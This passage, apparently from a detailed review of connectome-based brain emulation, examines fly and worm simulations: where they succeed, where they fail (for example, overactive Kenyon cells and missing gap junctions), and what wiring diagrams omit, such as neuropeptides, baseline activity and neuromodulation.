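The model clearly passed seven of 15 tests, which is respectable given that nothing in it was fitted to them. In one of the seven, bitter taste suppressed the sugar response, which surprised the team. They had predicted it wouldn't, because most of the neurons one step from MN9 on the bitter pathway are excitatory.

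The threshold for passing was low, though, so a pass shows only that a signal gets through, not that it has the right strength. When the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, MN9 fired at 1.9 Hz, compared with 93 Hz in Shiu's model. When they fired at 100 Hz, MN9 didn't fire at all. Muñoz Arias got MN9 to fire at about 20 Hz using the same value per synapse and a version of the BANC data with more synapses.

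### The 2% rule

Whether a pathway could drive an identified neuron depended most on the share of that neuron's input synapses it supplied. Every pathway that supplied about 2% or more could drive its target at some stimulation rate, and the seven that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

Real flies extend the proboscis when they step in something sweet, and this is one of the responses the simulation fails to reproduce. In BANC, the pathway from the legs supplies only 0.02% of MN9's input. Muñoz Arias found the same failure in BANC and MaleCNS. Sugar neurons on the mouthparts reach MN9 in two steps, but those on the legs take three or four, and their excitation fades along the way.

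The model's constants help explain why there is a threshold at all. In Shiu's model, an input firing steadily at 100 Hz needed about 50 synapses to make the next cell fire. More generally, $n$ excitatory synapses that are each active $r$ times per second will do so if

$$n \times r \times 0.275\ \text{mV} \times 0.005\ \text{s} > 7\ \text{mV}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n\,r > 5{,}100 \text{ per second, roughly}.$$

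Whether neurons activate their target depends on how many synapses they make onto it and how fast they fire, rather than on their share of its input. LC4 neurons supply 2.2% of the giant fiber's input. They failed to activate it at 40 Hz, which is why LC4 alone is listed as a failure, but they activated it at 80 Hz. A 2% share also means more synapses on a large neuron than on a small one.

The 2% figure is best seen as a rule of thumb for this model and these targets, since the team says it depends on the model's synaptic weight and firing threshold. They also predict, more loosely, that in living flies a pathway supplying a few percent of a neuron's input should drive it, while one supplying a hundredth of that should not. If that is true, biologists could use synapse counts alone to estimate which pathways can drive a neuron by themselves.

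### An escape signal that stops at the last synapse

The giant fiber is a descending neuron that makes a fly jump away from an approaching object. In the model, LPLC2 neurons, which detect such objects, supply 6.5% of the giant fiber's input. Stimulating them at 40 Hz made the giant fiber fire at about 45 Hz, but it did not fire in the rewired network.

The signal then has to pass from the giant fiber to the motor neuron of the jump muscle. The giant fiber makes only 13 chemical synapses onto that neuron, 0.5% of its input, so the signal didn't get through. In living flies the two cells also have a gap junction, a direct electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't include.

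The team added an ordinary connection by hand in place of the missing one and tried several strengths. The motor neuron began to follow the giant fiber when the added connection was equivalent to 104 synapses, and matched it spike for spike at 208 and above. A strong enough connection was bound to work, so this doesn't confirm much about the model. But it suggests that the failure comes from one missing connection, since the rest of the pathway already worked.

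### A steering neuron that passed for the wrong reason

Activating DNa02 on one side of a living fly turns the fly toward that side, because the legs there take shorter steps. In the silent network, stimulating DNa02 increased leg motor activity on the same side. The team had set this result as the criterion for passing.

But in the simulated body, more motor activity produces longer steps, which turn the fly away from the stimulated side. When the team stimulated the left DNa02 with no smell input and all the steering rules switched off, the fly turned 269° to the right. Stimulating the right DNa02 turned it 219° to the left. DNa02 still counts as one of the seven passes, even though it turned the simulated body in the opposite direction from a real fly.

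This is because, as with Phantom in Shiu's model, the silent network has no activity for the neuron to reduce. When the team gave every neuron random background input at 2 Hz, DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, as it should, but just missed the margin they had set in advance. In the simulated body, with the smell neurons firing at 120 Hz, stimulating DNa01 on the left turned the fly 116° to the left, and stimulating it on the right turned the fly 150° to the right. DNa02 still had no reliable effect under those conditions.

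Adding background activity isn't a general solution, because it helps some pathways and masks others. At 2 Hz the response to sugar was already too weak to pass, and at 20 Hz only the grooming neuron DNg12 still worked. Real neurons have different baseline rates, so giving them all the same random input is a crude substitute.

DNg12 has a different problem in the body. It activates the front legs, as a grooming command should, but NeuroMechFly's walking controller converts that activity into longer steps, so the fly walks faster instead of grooming.

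### Finding food

The team connected the network to NeuroMechFly with two rules, which they kept the same in every experiment. The sensory rule sets the firing of the smell neurons based on the odor at each side of the head, and the firing of certain visual neurons based on how dark the view is. The motor rule uses the activity of each leg's motor neurons to set the size of that leg's steps, and steers by shortening the steps on one side. The network and the body exchange signals every 50 milliseconds.

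The team ran 20 simulated flies through nine arenas containing 32 odor sources, most of them behind walls. Each fly had 20 seconds per arena.

| Fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Told where the sources are, but stops at walls | 29.00 (91%) |

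The groups didn't overlap. The worst fly with real wiring reached 27 sources, and the best rewired fly reached 11.

In the replay test, the team started the fly 30° off its original heading. With only its recorded leg commands, it reached an average of 2% of the sources in an arena, compared with 94% from the same start with its senses working. But any controller that steers by smell would fail this test, with or without a connectome.

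### One number from the connectome

The mushroom body is the fly's learning center, and its output neurons influence whether the fly approaches or avoids an odor. The model has 104 of these neurons. The team classified 75 as driving approach and 25 as driving avoidance, based on their neurotransmitters, and left four out. The difference in spikes between the two groups gives a number called the valence:

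$$v = \frac{N_{\text{approach}} - N_{\text{avoidance}}}{37.35}.$$

If $v$ is positive, the motor rule multiplies the step size on the side with more odor by

$$s = 1 - 0.8\,v\,\tanh\!\big((500\,a)^2\big),$$

where $a$ is the difference in odor between the two sides divided by the average. The legs on that side take shorter steps, so the fly turns toward the odor. If $v$ is negative, the rule shortens the steps on the other side and the fly turns away.

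The rule takes $a$ directly from the simulated arena, so the connectome doesn't have to compute the odor's direction. The rule is also extremely sensitive. If the odor is 0.3% stronger on the left, the tanh term is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, although the smell neurons on each side change their firing by only about a quarter of a spike per second.

With the real wiring, $v$ averages 1.41, which makes $s$ slightly negative, so the rule uses its minimum of 0.3. The left legs then take steps less than a third their normal size, and the fly turns sharply toward the odor. In the rewired network, $v$ is 0.11, so $s$ is 0.91 and the fly barely turns. The difference in $v$ alone could explain the gap between 95% and 18%.

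The team tested that possibility by fixing the valence by hand. They used an arena with three odor sources behind a wall:

| Network | Valence from the network | Valence fixed at 1.44 | Valence fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 3.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Rewired | 0.10 | 2.55 | – |

A fly with no working mushroom body found every food source once the team supplied the right value for valence, and so did 17 of the 20 rewired flies. Leg motor neurons in the rewired network still fired at about two thirds of the normal rate, but the fly could find food despite this. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments test what the connectome supplies to the steering rule, and don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

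Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole setup from the published description and got a similar pattern. His version was less successful and did not meet the standard he had set for a faithful copy. It reached 22.8 sources with the real wiring and 6.2 with the rewired network. When he switched off the odor rule, the fly with real wiring reached only 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk, even though its valence was unchanged. When he fixed the valence at 1, the real wiring reached 23.5 sources, the rewired network 22.9, and the network without a mushroom body 24.8.

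He also found that the comparison between real and rewired networks depends on how the interface scales the valence. The divisor of 37.35 comes from the output of the real wiring, which may give that wiring the kind of false advantage Liu warned about. When Muñoz Arias ran the MaleCNS connectome, he set the divisor separately for each network, and the rewired version reached more sources than the real one, 23.6 against 19.7. This choice arguably overcorrects, because it can turn a weak output into a strong valence.

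The real wiring carries activity from the smell neurons through several layers to the output neurons much better than the rewired network does. But the resulting signal hardly changes, and a constant signal works just as well for finding food. The output neurons fired about 154 spikes every 50 milliseconds in all 180 runs, and the average varied by less than 1% between runs.

This may be why the flies can still navigate after so much damage. Flies missing a random 20% of the neurons that the interface doesn't use directly still found an average of 2.5 of the three sources. Removing the 1% with the most synapses was fatal, but mainly because the legs almost stopped moving.

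### Too many active Kenyon cells

The steady output reflects a serious error inside the model. In a real fly, smell neurons excite projection neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. The projection neurons excite Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, which connect to the output neurons. Only about 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to any one odor, so different odors activate mostly different cells. This helps a fly learn about one smell without changing its response to others.

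The team presented two odors to the network without a body, using a separate set of smell neurons for each. Each odor activated 68% of the 4,504 Kenyon cells. Of the 5% of cells that responded most to each odor, 90% were the same, so the model hardly distinguished the two odors.

Most of these cells fired even without an odor. The network stayed quiet if it started from silence, but smell neurons firing at just 5 Hz were enough to activate it. When the team then removed that input, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing.

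The main cause is a loop in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons excite local neurons, which connect cells within the lobe, and 105 of the 429 local neurons excite the projection neurons in return. These 105 cells make a median of 3,029 output synapses each, over six times the median for local neurons that release GABA. In living flies, much of the excitatory cells' effect on projection neurons passes through gap junctions, and inhibition between the lobe's odor channels is stronger than excitation. The model leaves out the gap junctions and counts every chemical synapse at full strength, so activity in the loop sustains itself.

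No single type of local neuron was responsible. Silencing the most influential type reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%. Silencing all 11 excitatory types together reduced it to 3%, far below the 40% the team expected from adding up their separate effects.

Another possible cause was APL, a neuron on each side of the brain that inhibits Kenyon cells and keeps their responses sparse. The software that predicts neurotransmitters from images had labeled both APL neurons as releasing acetylcholine, although they release GABA, so in the model they excited the cells they should have inhibited. The team knew about the error but kept it in the main model to test the connectome without correcting individual cells.

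In a separate test, the only one they hadn't planned in advance, the team gave APL the right sign. The share of active Kenyon cells fell from 68% to 42%, a big improvement but still several times too high. Correcting the signs of all the other neurons whose transmitters had been verified experimentally made no further difference.

Muñoz Arias found the same loop in his BANC simulation. Odor input left about 7,900 neurons firing indefinitely, which he fixed by correcting APL and removing the excitatory local neurons' output within the antennal lobe.

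What worked best in Minnick's model was weakening the output of the excitatory local neurons:

| Strength of their output synapses | Kenyon cells active | Overlap between the two odors' most active cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as read) | 68% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 61% |
| 0.15 | 6.1% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 24% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 41% |

The team had decided beforehand to use the largest value that left 3 to 15% of Kenyon cells active with an overlap of at most 50%, which was 0.15. Because they chose this value to match the fly, the 6.1% isn't evidence that the model is right. The same setting gave 5 to 17% across eight different odors, which is more encouraging.

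The repair also works only for moderate input. In the simulated body, an odor drives all the smell neurons at around 120 Hz, and 68% of the Kenyon cells still fire in the adjusted model. The sensory rule is partly responsible, since each test odor outside the body activated only a few kinds of smell neuron.

A model can therefore find food almost perfectly while the activity inside it is badly wrong, and testing its navigation alone would not reveal the problem. The steering rule required only a positive number, which a constantly active mushroom body could supply.

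### Learning to avoid an odor that isn't there

The error did matter when the team tried to teach the simulated fly. Real flies learn to avoid an odor if they smell it while being punished. Dopamine neurons signal the punishment, and the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to certain output neurons weaken. Those output neurons mostly drive approach, so the balance shifts toward avoidance.

The team made 8,377 of these connections changeable. Each one stored a trace of its Kenyon cell's recent spikes, which decayed with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. While an artificial dopamine signal was on, the connection weakened in proportion to that trace and to the output neuron's firing. Real flies don't need the output neuron's firing for this weakening, and leaving it out of the rule didn't change which simulated flies reached the food. Training took six episodes of six seconds each.

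The training appeared to work very well. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had found the odor source before training, but none reached it afterward, and they typically came no closer than 20 millimeters.

But the team also ran a control with the dopamine signal but no odor. A real fly shouldn't learn to avoid a smell that was absent during the punishment. The simulated flies did avoid it, with a valence of −0.29, and none reached the source. Most of the Kenyon cells were firing even without an odor, so the dopamine signal weakened their synapses whether or not the odor was there.

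With the excitatory local neurons' output scaled to 0.15, the results were much more like those of a real fly:

| Model and training | Valence afterward | Flies reaching the odor, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| As read, odor with dopamine | −0.33 | 0 |
| As read, dopamine alone | −0.29 | 0 |
| Adjusted, odor with dopamine | −0.53 | 0 |
| Adjusted, dopamine alone | 1.38 | 20 |

Learning in the adjusted model had become associative, meaning it depended on the odor and the dopamine signal occurring together. Far too many Kenyon cells were still active when the odor was present, but now only about 12% fired when it was absent, so dopamine alone had little to weaken. Associative learning in this model therefore requires the Kenyon cells' activity to depend on the odor, but doesn't require it to be sparse.

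Sparseness probably matters more for telling odors apart, which the team tested only outside the simulated body. After they trained the adjusted network on one odor, its response to an odor that uses entirely different smell neurons also fell. That drop was 13 to 28% as large as the drop for the trained odor, depending on the strength of training. When the two odors shared three of their five groups of smell neurons, it was 70 to 96% as large.

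The avoidance also depended on how the team read the output neurons. In another version, they defined valence as the total number of spikes from all 104 output neurons and let dopamine weaken every connection from the Kenyon cells. The total can't be negative, so the steering rule could never turn the fly away, and 19 of the 20 trained flies still reached the odor. Using the balance between approach and avoidance is more realistic, because activating different output neurons attracts or repels flies in experiments. But a line of code written by the team switches the simulated fly from walking toward the odor to walking away from it.

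The failed control suggests an experiment on living flies. The team predicts that if researchers kept a fly's Kenyon cells active without an odor, punishment alone would make the fly less attracted to an odor it had not smelled during training.

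## What does a wiring diagram leave out, and how much does it matter?

Minnick and colleagues traced several of their model's errors to omissions or mistakes in the connectome, but they could do this only where earlier experiments had shown how real neurons behave. To measure how much a wiring diagram misses overall, researchers must activate neurons throughout a living brain and compare how the activity spreads with predictions based on the wiring. The most thorough attempt so far used the worm *C. elegans*.

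### Activating a worm's neurons one at a time

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred worms whose neurons all carry a light-sensitive protein, a calcium sensor that glows when the cell is active, and colored labels that identify the cell. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron with light for up to half a second, and recorded how the others responded. Every 30 seconds they moved to another neuron. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

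Only 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response. As expected, neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons farther apart in the wiring. But a large fraction of the pairs joined by a synapse passed an equally strict test for having no response.

That alone doesn't prove the wiring diagram misleading, because signals traveling by other routes can cancel out. The team therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. The team then scored how well the model predicted the size of each response:

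$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - m\,x_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted response for pair $k$, $y_k$ is the measured one, $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response, and $m$ is a scaling factor fitted to the data. A perfect model would score 1, but this one scored below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Next, the team used an optimizer to set the strength and sign of every connection without adding new ones. The predictions improved but remained poor. So unknown strengths and signs don't explain the whole mismatch in this kind of model.

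### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons can also signal to cells they have no synapse with, by releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid. To see how much this signaling contributes, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. A smaller share of neuron pairs showed a response than in normal worms, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly.

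The clearest example is the neuron RID, which makes only a few weak synapses but releases several neuropeptides. When the team activated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the wiring-based model predicted no response. All three have receptors for RID's peptides, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

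The team then searched for other pairs that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. That is only 4% of the 1,310 responsive pairs, but the search would have missed any pair that also communicates through synapses. These signals traveled about as fast as other signals, some in under a second, so a modeler can't treat them all as slow changes in the worm's overall state.

The experiment has limitations. When free to move, the engineered worms crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Drifting chemicals may also work unusually well in an animal a millimeter long. A fly's brain is bigger, and nobody has done the same experiment in flies.

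### A model that narrows the gap

Later work from the same laboratory makes the wiring look much more useful. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted a simple model to part of the data. Roughly, it has the form

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + u(t) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the activity of all the neurons and $u$ is the stimulation. The entry $A_{ij}$ can differ from zero only if neuron $j$ has a synapse onto neuron $i$. The model can still explain responses between unconnected neurons. After two steps, neuron $j$ affects neuron $i$ by $\sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$, which adds up every route through one intermediate cell.

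In worms left out of the fitting, the model predicted responses 92% as well as repeat measurements did. It did much worse with a shuffled connectome, and letting it use connections that aren't in the connectome didn't help.

The 92% is relative to how well responses in one group of worms correlate with those in another, so it doesn't mean that the model explains 92% of the worm's neural activity. If the correlation between the two groups were 0.5, for example, the model's would be 0.46. Randi and colleagues found that responses varied a great deal between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign. Internal states and chemical signals may cause some of that variation, and a measure based on reproducibility excludes it.

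As with fitted fly models, the optimizer may also have strengthened wired routes to compensate for the missing peptide signals. Testing whether the model could predict the mutants' responses from data on normal worms would be useful, but the model has no separate peptide signal to switch off. Creamer told The Transmitter that such signaling may account for a minority of communication overall, yet "for any individual connection it may be very important" (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*).

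It would be wrong to read the wiring as a map of influence even where the fitted model succeeds.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the anatomical wiring with the measured responses. It finds that groups of densely wired neurons mostly don't match groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The most connected neurons also differ between the two maps, and the published version reports that only one pair, AVEL and AVER, belongs to the core of both.

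### Why the worm has no accepted emulation

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, and its 302 neurons are easy to simulate on an ordinary computer. Much of the delay in emulating the worm comes from missing measurements. Researchers first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, developed labels that identify every neuron in a recording in 2021, and published the atlas of responses in 2023.

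The original diagram was also a composite of several animals, including a larva and a male. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings from only a few types of worm neuron. Most worm neurons seem to use graded voltages instead of spikes, so modelers can't simply reuse the standard spiking equations. None of the worm simulations covered in the report includes neuropeptides.

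These gaps limit the existing models. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates basic crawling, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can't respond to what it senses. BAAIWorm (2024) adds sensory feedback, and its worm crawls toward food in a realistic zigzag. But it covers only 136 neurons, and its developers checked only five of them against electrical recordings. They used an optimizer to set the properties of the synapses.

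Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could forecast neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that forecasting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called the worm models "largely unsatisfying" and asked Brunton's team to discuss why.

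### Comparing fly wiring with recorded activity

In flies, most comparisons of wiring and activity cover brain regions instead of single neurons. Researchers count the connections between each pair of regions, measure how closely the two regions' activity rises and falls together, and correlate the two measures. A 2021 comparison found a correlation of 0.74 across 37 regions, so connection counts accounted for about 55% of the variation in how closely regions' activity matched. Wiring and activity matched closely in some regions, but activity in others, including the mushroom body, depended more on indirect connections.

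*Functional connectivity, structural connectivity, and inter-individual variability in Drosophila melanogaster* repeated the comparison with recordings from eight flies and divided the brain more and more finely:

| Number of regions | Correlation between wiring and activity |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| About 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| About 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.57 |

The match gets worse as the regions get smaller. Some of the decline probably comes from noise and differences between flies, since the recorded flies weren't the one that was mapped. *eLife*'s editors also judged the evidence incomplete because of the analysis methods.

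Even the high correlations are weak support for an emulation. Human studies find a correlation of 0.66 across 66 regions using brain scans that trace large bundles of fibers and can't detect individual synapses. If such a crude map does nearly as well, we can learn little from the correlation about how much synaptic detail matters. It also doesn't show which region drives which.

Recordings from individual cell types are more informative. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded the visual responses of 43 types of fly neuron and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The connectome accurately predicted which orientations a cell prefers but was surprisingly poor at predicting the size of its receptive field, the area of the visual scene it responds to. According to the review *Connectomes*,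 recordings have also confirmed Seung's prediction about the orientation preferences of another group of cells, the Dm3 neurons.

A cell's preferred orientation depends on how its inputs are arranged, which the connectome records. The size of its receptive field also depends on whether weak inputs at the field's edges can affect the cell, which synapse counts may not show.

### Synaptic strength and the shape of a neuron

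A synapse's strength depends on how much transmitter it releases and how many receptors the next cell has. Currier and Clandinin found that a neuron's strongest inputs have a disproportionate influence on its responses. Some synapses may do nothing, since mice appear to have many silent ones.

Modelers don't agree on how to use synapse counts. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe two options, which are to use the absolute number of synapses in a connection or the fraction of the receiving neuron's inputs that they make up. If 20 synapses land on a neuron with 200 inputs and another 20 land on a neuron with 2,000, the two connections are equally strong by absolute number, but by fraction the connection to the neuron with 200 inputs is ten times stronger. Using fractions has some physical basis, because a larger cell usually has more membrane for current to leak through, so each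 synapse changes its voltage less.

A neuron's shape matters too. In a long, uniform branch, a steady voltage change fades with distance as

$$V(x) = V_0\,e^{-x/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the branch's thickness and membrane. A synapse two of these lengths away has only about 14% of its original effect. The connectome records where each synapse sits, but Shiu's model treats every neuron as a single point and discards this information.

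Modeling each neuron as a single unit is a poor approximation for APL, the large neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells, and for CT1, a giant cell in the visual system, because different parts of these cells can be active separately. Lappalainen and colleagues partly dealt with this by treating CT1 as two cell types.

A wiring diagram also leaves out ion channels, which help determine how quickly each cell responds. Researchers can measure their properties in individual fly neurons but not across the whole brain. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that light microscopes can see synapses, could eventually help because it also preserves labels on particular proteins. Researchers would still have to work out how a given amount of protein affects a cell's voltage.

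A more direct approach is to measure how one neuron influences another. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman, 2018) did this for 70 pairs of cell types in the fly's navigation center. Covering all 139,255 neurons in FlyWire at the rate of Randi's worm experiments would take more than six years of continuous recording, even if a microscope could follow every neuron at once. Those experiments recorded for at most 75 hours to cover the 188 neurons in the worm's head, or 24 minutes per neuron.

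*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating neurons at random and using the connectome as a first guess about which ones can affect each other. This should greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the researchers have tested the method only in simulations.

### Baseline activity and gap junctions

Phantom probably affects feeding by silencing a neuron that is active without any stimulus. The worm experiments also depend on baseline activity. Randi and colleagues found that 11% of reliable responses were inhibitory, but consider this a minimum because they could detect inhibition only in neurons that were already active.

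Baseline activity can also favor one behavior over another. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the neurons for crawling forward settled at higher activity without stimulation than those for reversing. A model in which every neuron starts silent can't have this bias.

Researchers can only partly measure baseline activity across a fly brain. Calcium imaging can cover tens of thousands of neurons, but the changes in brightness don't translate directly into firing rates. Voltage imaging can detect individual spikes, but nobody has used it to record nearly all the neurons in any brain.

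Gap junctions often pass current in both directions, which can make the connected cells act together. The clearest effect of leaving them out of the fly simulations is that the giant fiber fails to trigger a jump. In worms, the left and right neurons of a pair often share gap junctions, and they were eight times as likely to respond to each other as two randomly chosen neurons. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), an earlier version of the premotor study, suggests that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles when a worm switches between forward and backward movement.

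Even the worm's maps miss some gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest scanning a worm at high enough resolution to identify them reliably. Until someone does the same for a fly, modelers will have to add gap junctions to their models using experiments on particular cells.

### One circuit, many rhythms

The best evidence about neuromodulation comes from crabs and lobsters. About 30 neurons in their stomatogastric ganglion control the stomach muscles, and these neurons can keep producing rhythms after researchers move the ganglion to a dish. Eve Marder and other neuroscientists have shown that different modulators change the speed of the rhythm and which neurons take part, without changing the wiring. Randi and colleagues describe modulation as selecting from "a menu of possible latent circuits".

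Very different settings can also produce nearly identical rhythms. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), which Minnick and colleagues cite. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the ganglion, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells.

This partly helps emulation, since a model may be able to behave like an animal without matching that animal's exact values. But it also means that averaging measurements from several animals can fail. Suppose a rhythm appears only when the product of two properties, $a$ and $b$, is close to 10. One animal might have $a=1$ and $b=10$, and another $a=10$ and $b=1$. Both animals have the rhythm, but a model with the average values, 5.5 and 5.5, lacks it because their product is about 30. Fly modelers face this risk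 because they combine one fly's wiring with measurements from many others.

Modulation is hard to measure because there are so many chemical signals. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Gene expression can show which cells could send or receive a signal, but not when they do. Fluorescent sensors can detect only a small fraction of these chemicals in living animals. In flies, the experiment on Usnea shows that peptides can matter even for a simple feeding response.

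Internal states such as hunger or arousal affect many neurons at once. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that in recordings from freely moving worms, the activity of some neurons reflected different aspects of behavior depending on the worm's state.

A connectome can reveal some of the routes by which a state such as aggression acts. The review *Connectomes* describes two types of fly neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, that seem to work as a switch between two visual pathways for fly-sized objects. They are wired to neurons that promote aggression, which suggested that an aggressive state might flip the switch. Experiments then showed that aggression triggered by light depends on this switch. But the wiring can't show whether a particular fly is in an aggressive state, so a modeler has to supply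 that from recordings or behavior.

### Learning, glia and mistakes in the map

Synapses also change with experience, but a connectome captures them at a single moment. In flies, synapses change this way in the internal compass as well as the mushroom body. *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* describes worms that quickly get used to a repeated stimulus, while the influence of some neurons on others shifts without an obvious change in the neurons' activity. Researchers can study plasticity at chosen synapses, but they cannot determine the learning rule or current strength of every synapse in a fly brain.

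Glia, the nervous system's support cells, also affect signaling. For example, glia called astrocytes regulate how synapses transmit signals and how those synapses change with experience. Electron microscope images show the shape and position of glia but not their activity. None of the fly models described so far simulates that activity, so nobody knows how much of the models' error comes from leaving it out.

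Mistakes in the map itself are easier to fix. In the comparison of wiring with recordings from eight flies, the earlier partial map had more detected synapses than FlyWire in the mushroom body and fewer in the visual system. Activity correlated with the earlier map at 0.73 and with FlyWire at 0.68, so the choice of map made only a modest difference at this coarse scale.

A wrong sign can be much worse, as the APL error showed, and correcting the transmitter label doesn't always fix it. The worm neuron AFD releases glutamate, which should inhibit its partner AIY, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. Finding the sign of such a connection requires recording from the receiving cell.

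### Would a few corrections be enough?

The optimistic view is that most of the function is already in the wiring, and that correcting the signs of some connections, adding baseline activity and including the main gap junctions would recover it. The fly simulations offer some support: adding a single connection let the escape signal reach the jump muscle, and weakening one group of neurons made learning depend on the odor. Creamer's fitted worm model also did well without connections beyond the known wiring.

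However, researchers found these corrections by comparing the model with what they already knew about real flies. A correction that helps in one circuit can do harm in another, as background activity did. Even if each behavior needs only a few corrections, the whole brain may need a great many.

The alternative is to measure much more of the brain's molecular and electrical state. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for whole-brain measurements that go beyond the connectome, starting with small animals such as the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals, then testing which details matter. But more detail doesn't guarantee a better model. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* cited the failed Blue Brain project and Marder's work as reasons for doubt.

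Recording how neurons affect each other may be more worthwhile than either approach alone, because the recordings capture the combined effect of everything the connectome omits. In worms, Randi and colleagues predicted spontaneous activity better from measured responses than from the wiring. But such measurements apply only to the state the animal was in, so recordings from a fed, motionless fly may not predict what a hungry fly does when it can walk around.

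The evidence so far favors a few corrections for fast reflexes and broader measurement for behavior that depends on an animal's state:

| Behavior | Omission or error that seems to matter most | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter taste blocking the response to sugar | Sign of glutamate synapses | Changing the sign in a model abolished the effect |
| Detecting the direction of motion | Speed of each cell type and strength of its synapses | Fitted models match recordings, random values don't |
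| Steering | Baseline activity | Adding it corrected one steering neuron in a model, but not another |
| Escape jump | Gap junctions | Known in living flies, and a substitute worked in a model |
| Telling odors apart | Synaptic strength in the antennal lobe and the sign of APL | Adjusting either one in a model made Kenyon cells more selective or less active |
| Feeding according to hunger or thirst | Neuromodulation and internal state | Experiments on living flies, with no working model yet |

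Glia and missed synapses aren't in the table because nobody has traced an error in a fly simulation to either. That may only be because they are harder to test. Researchers can flip a sign in a model within minutes, but they would need to know what glia do before they could add working ones.

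## How faithful must an emulation be to predict an animal?

How faithful a model must be depends on what it has to predict. A modeler needs roughly the right synapse counts and signs to predict that sugar makes flies extend the proboscis. Predicting whether a particular fly will stop and eat also requires knowing how hungry it is, and perhaps what it has learned.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) similarly argues that a connectome lists the connections between neurons but doesn't show which neurons are enough to produce a given computation at a given fidelity. In the walking simulations of Pugliese and colleagues, three neurons were enough to produce a rhythm, but the full model of more than 4,000 neurons couldn't coordinate the left and right legs.

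It helps to separate six kinds of prediction, which get roughly harder from top to bottom:

| What the model has to predict | How far fly models have got |
|---|---|
| Which neurons matter for a behavior | Good for reflexes. Shiu's model found 10 of the 14 cell types that move the rostrum, with one false alarm |
| The direction of a response | Mixed. Bitter taste suppresses feeding, as it should, but the steering neuron DNa02 turned a simulated body the wrong way |
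| Activity over time | Good for motion detectors in fitted models. Poor in the untrained brain and nerve cord, where 68% of Kenyon cells respond to an odor instead of 5 to 10% |
| How often flies do each thing | Barely tested |
| What one particular fly does | None of the simulations described so far attempts this |
| What a fly does in a new situation | A few successes, such as DNb08's effect on the legs, but no working model of hunger or thirst |

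The order isn't strict, since Minnick's simulated fly found nearly all the food even though its Kenyon cells behaved very unlike a real fly's. The first row is enough for a biologist who wants to know which neurons to silence next, but anyone who wants to use a model in place of an animal needs the last.

### One dead fly and many living ones

Researchers have to kill a fly to map its connectome, so they test the model against other flies, usually by comparing its output with those flies' average behavior. This works for reflexes because the strong connections between neurons are nearly the same in every fly.

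Schlegel and colleagues compared both sides of the FlyWire brain with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. They treated all the synapses from one cell type to another as a single connection. Only 53% of the hemibrain's connections also appeared in FlyWire, but most of the missing ones were weak. Connections with more than ten synapses, which contain about 79% of all synapses, appeared in the other brain halves over 90% of the time. Connections that supply more than 2.6% of the target's input appeared 99% of the time.

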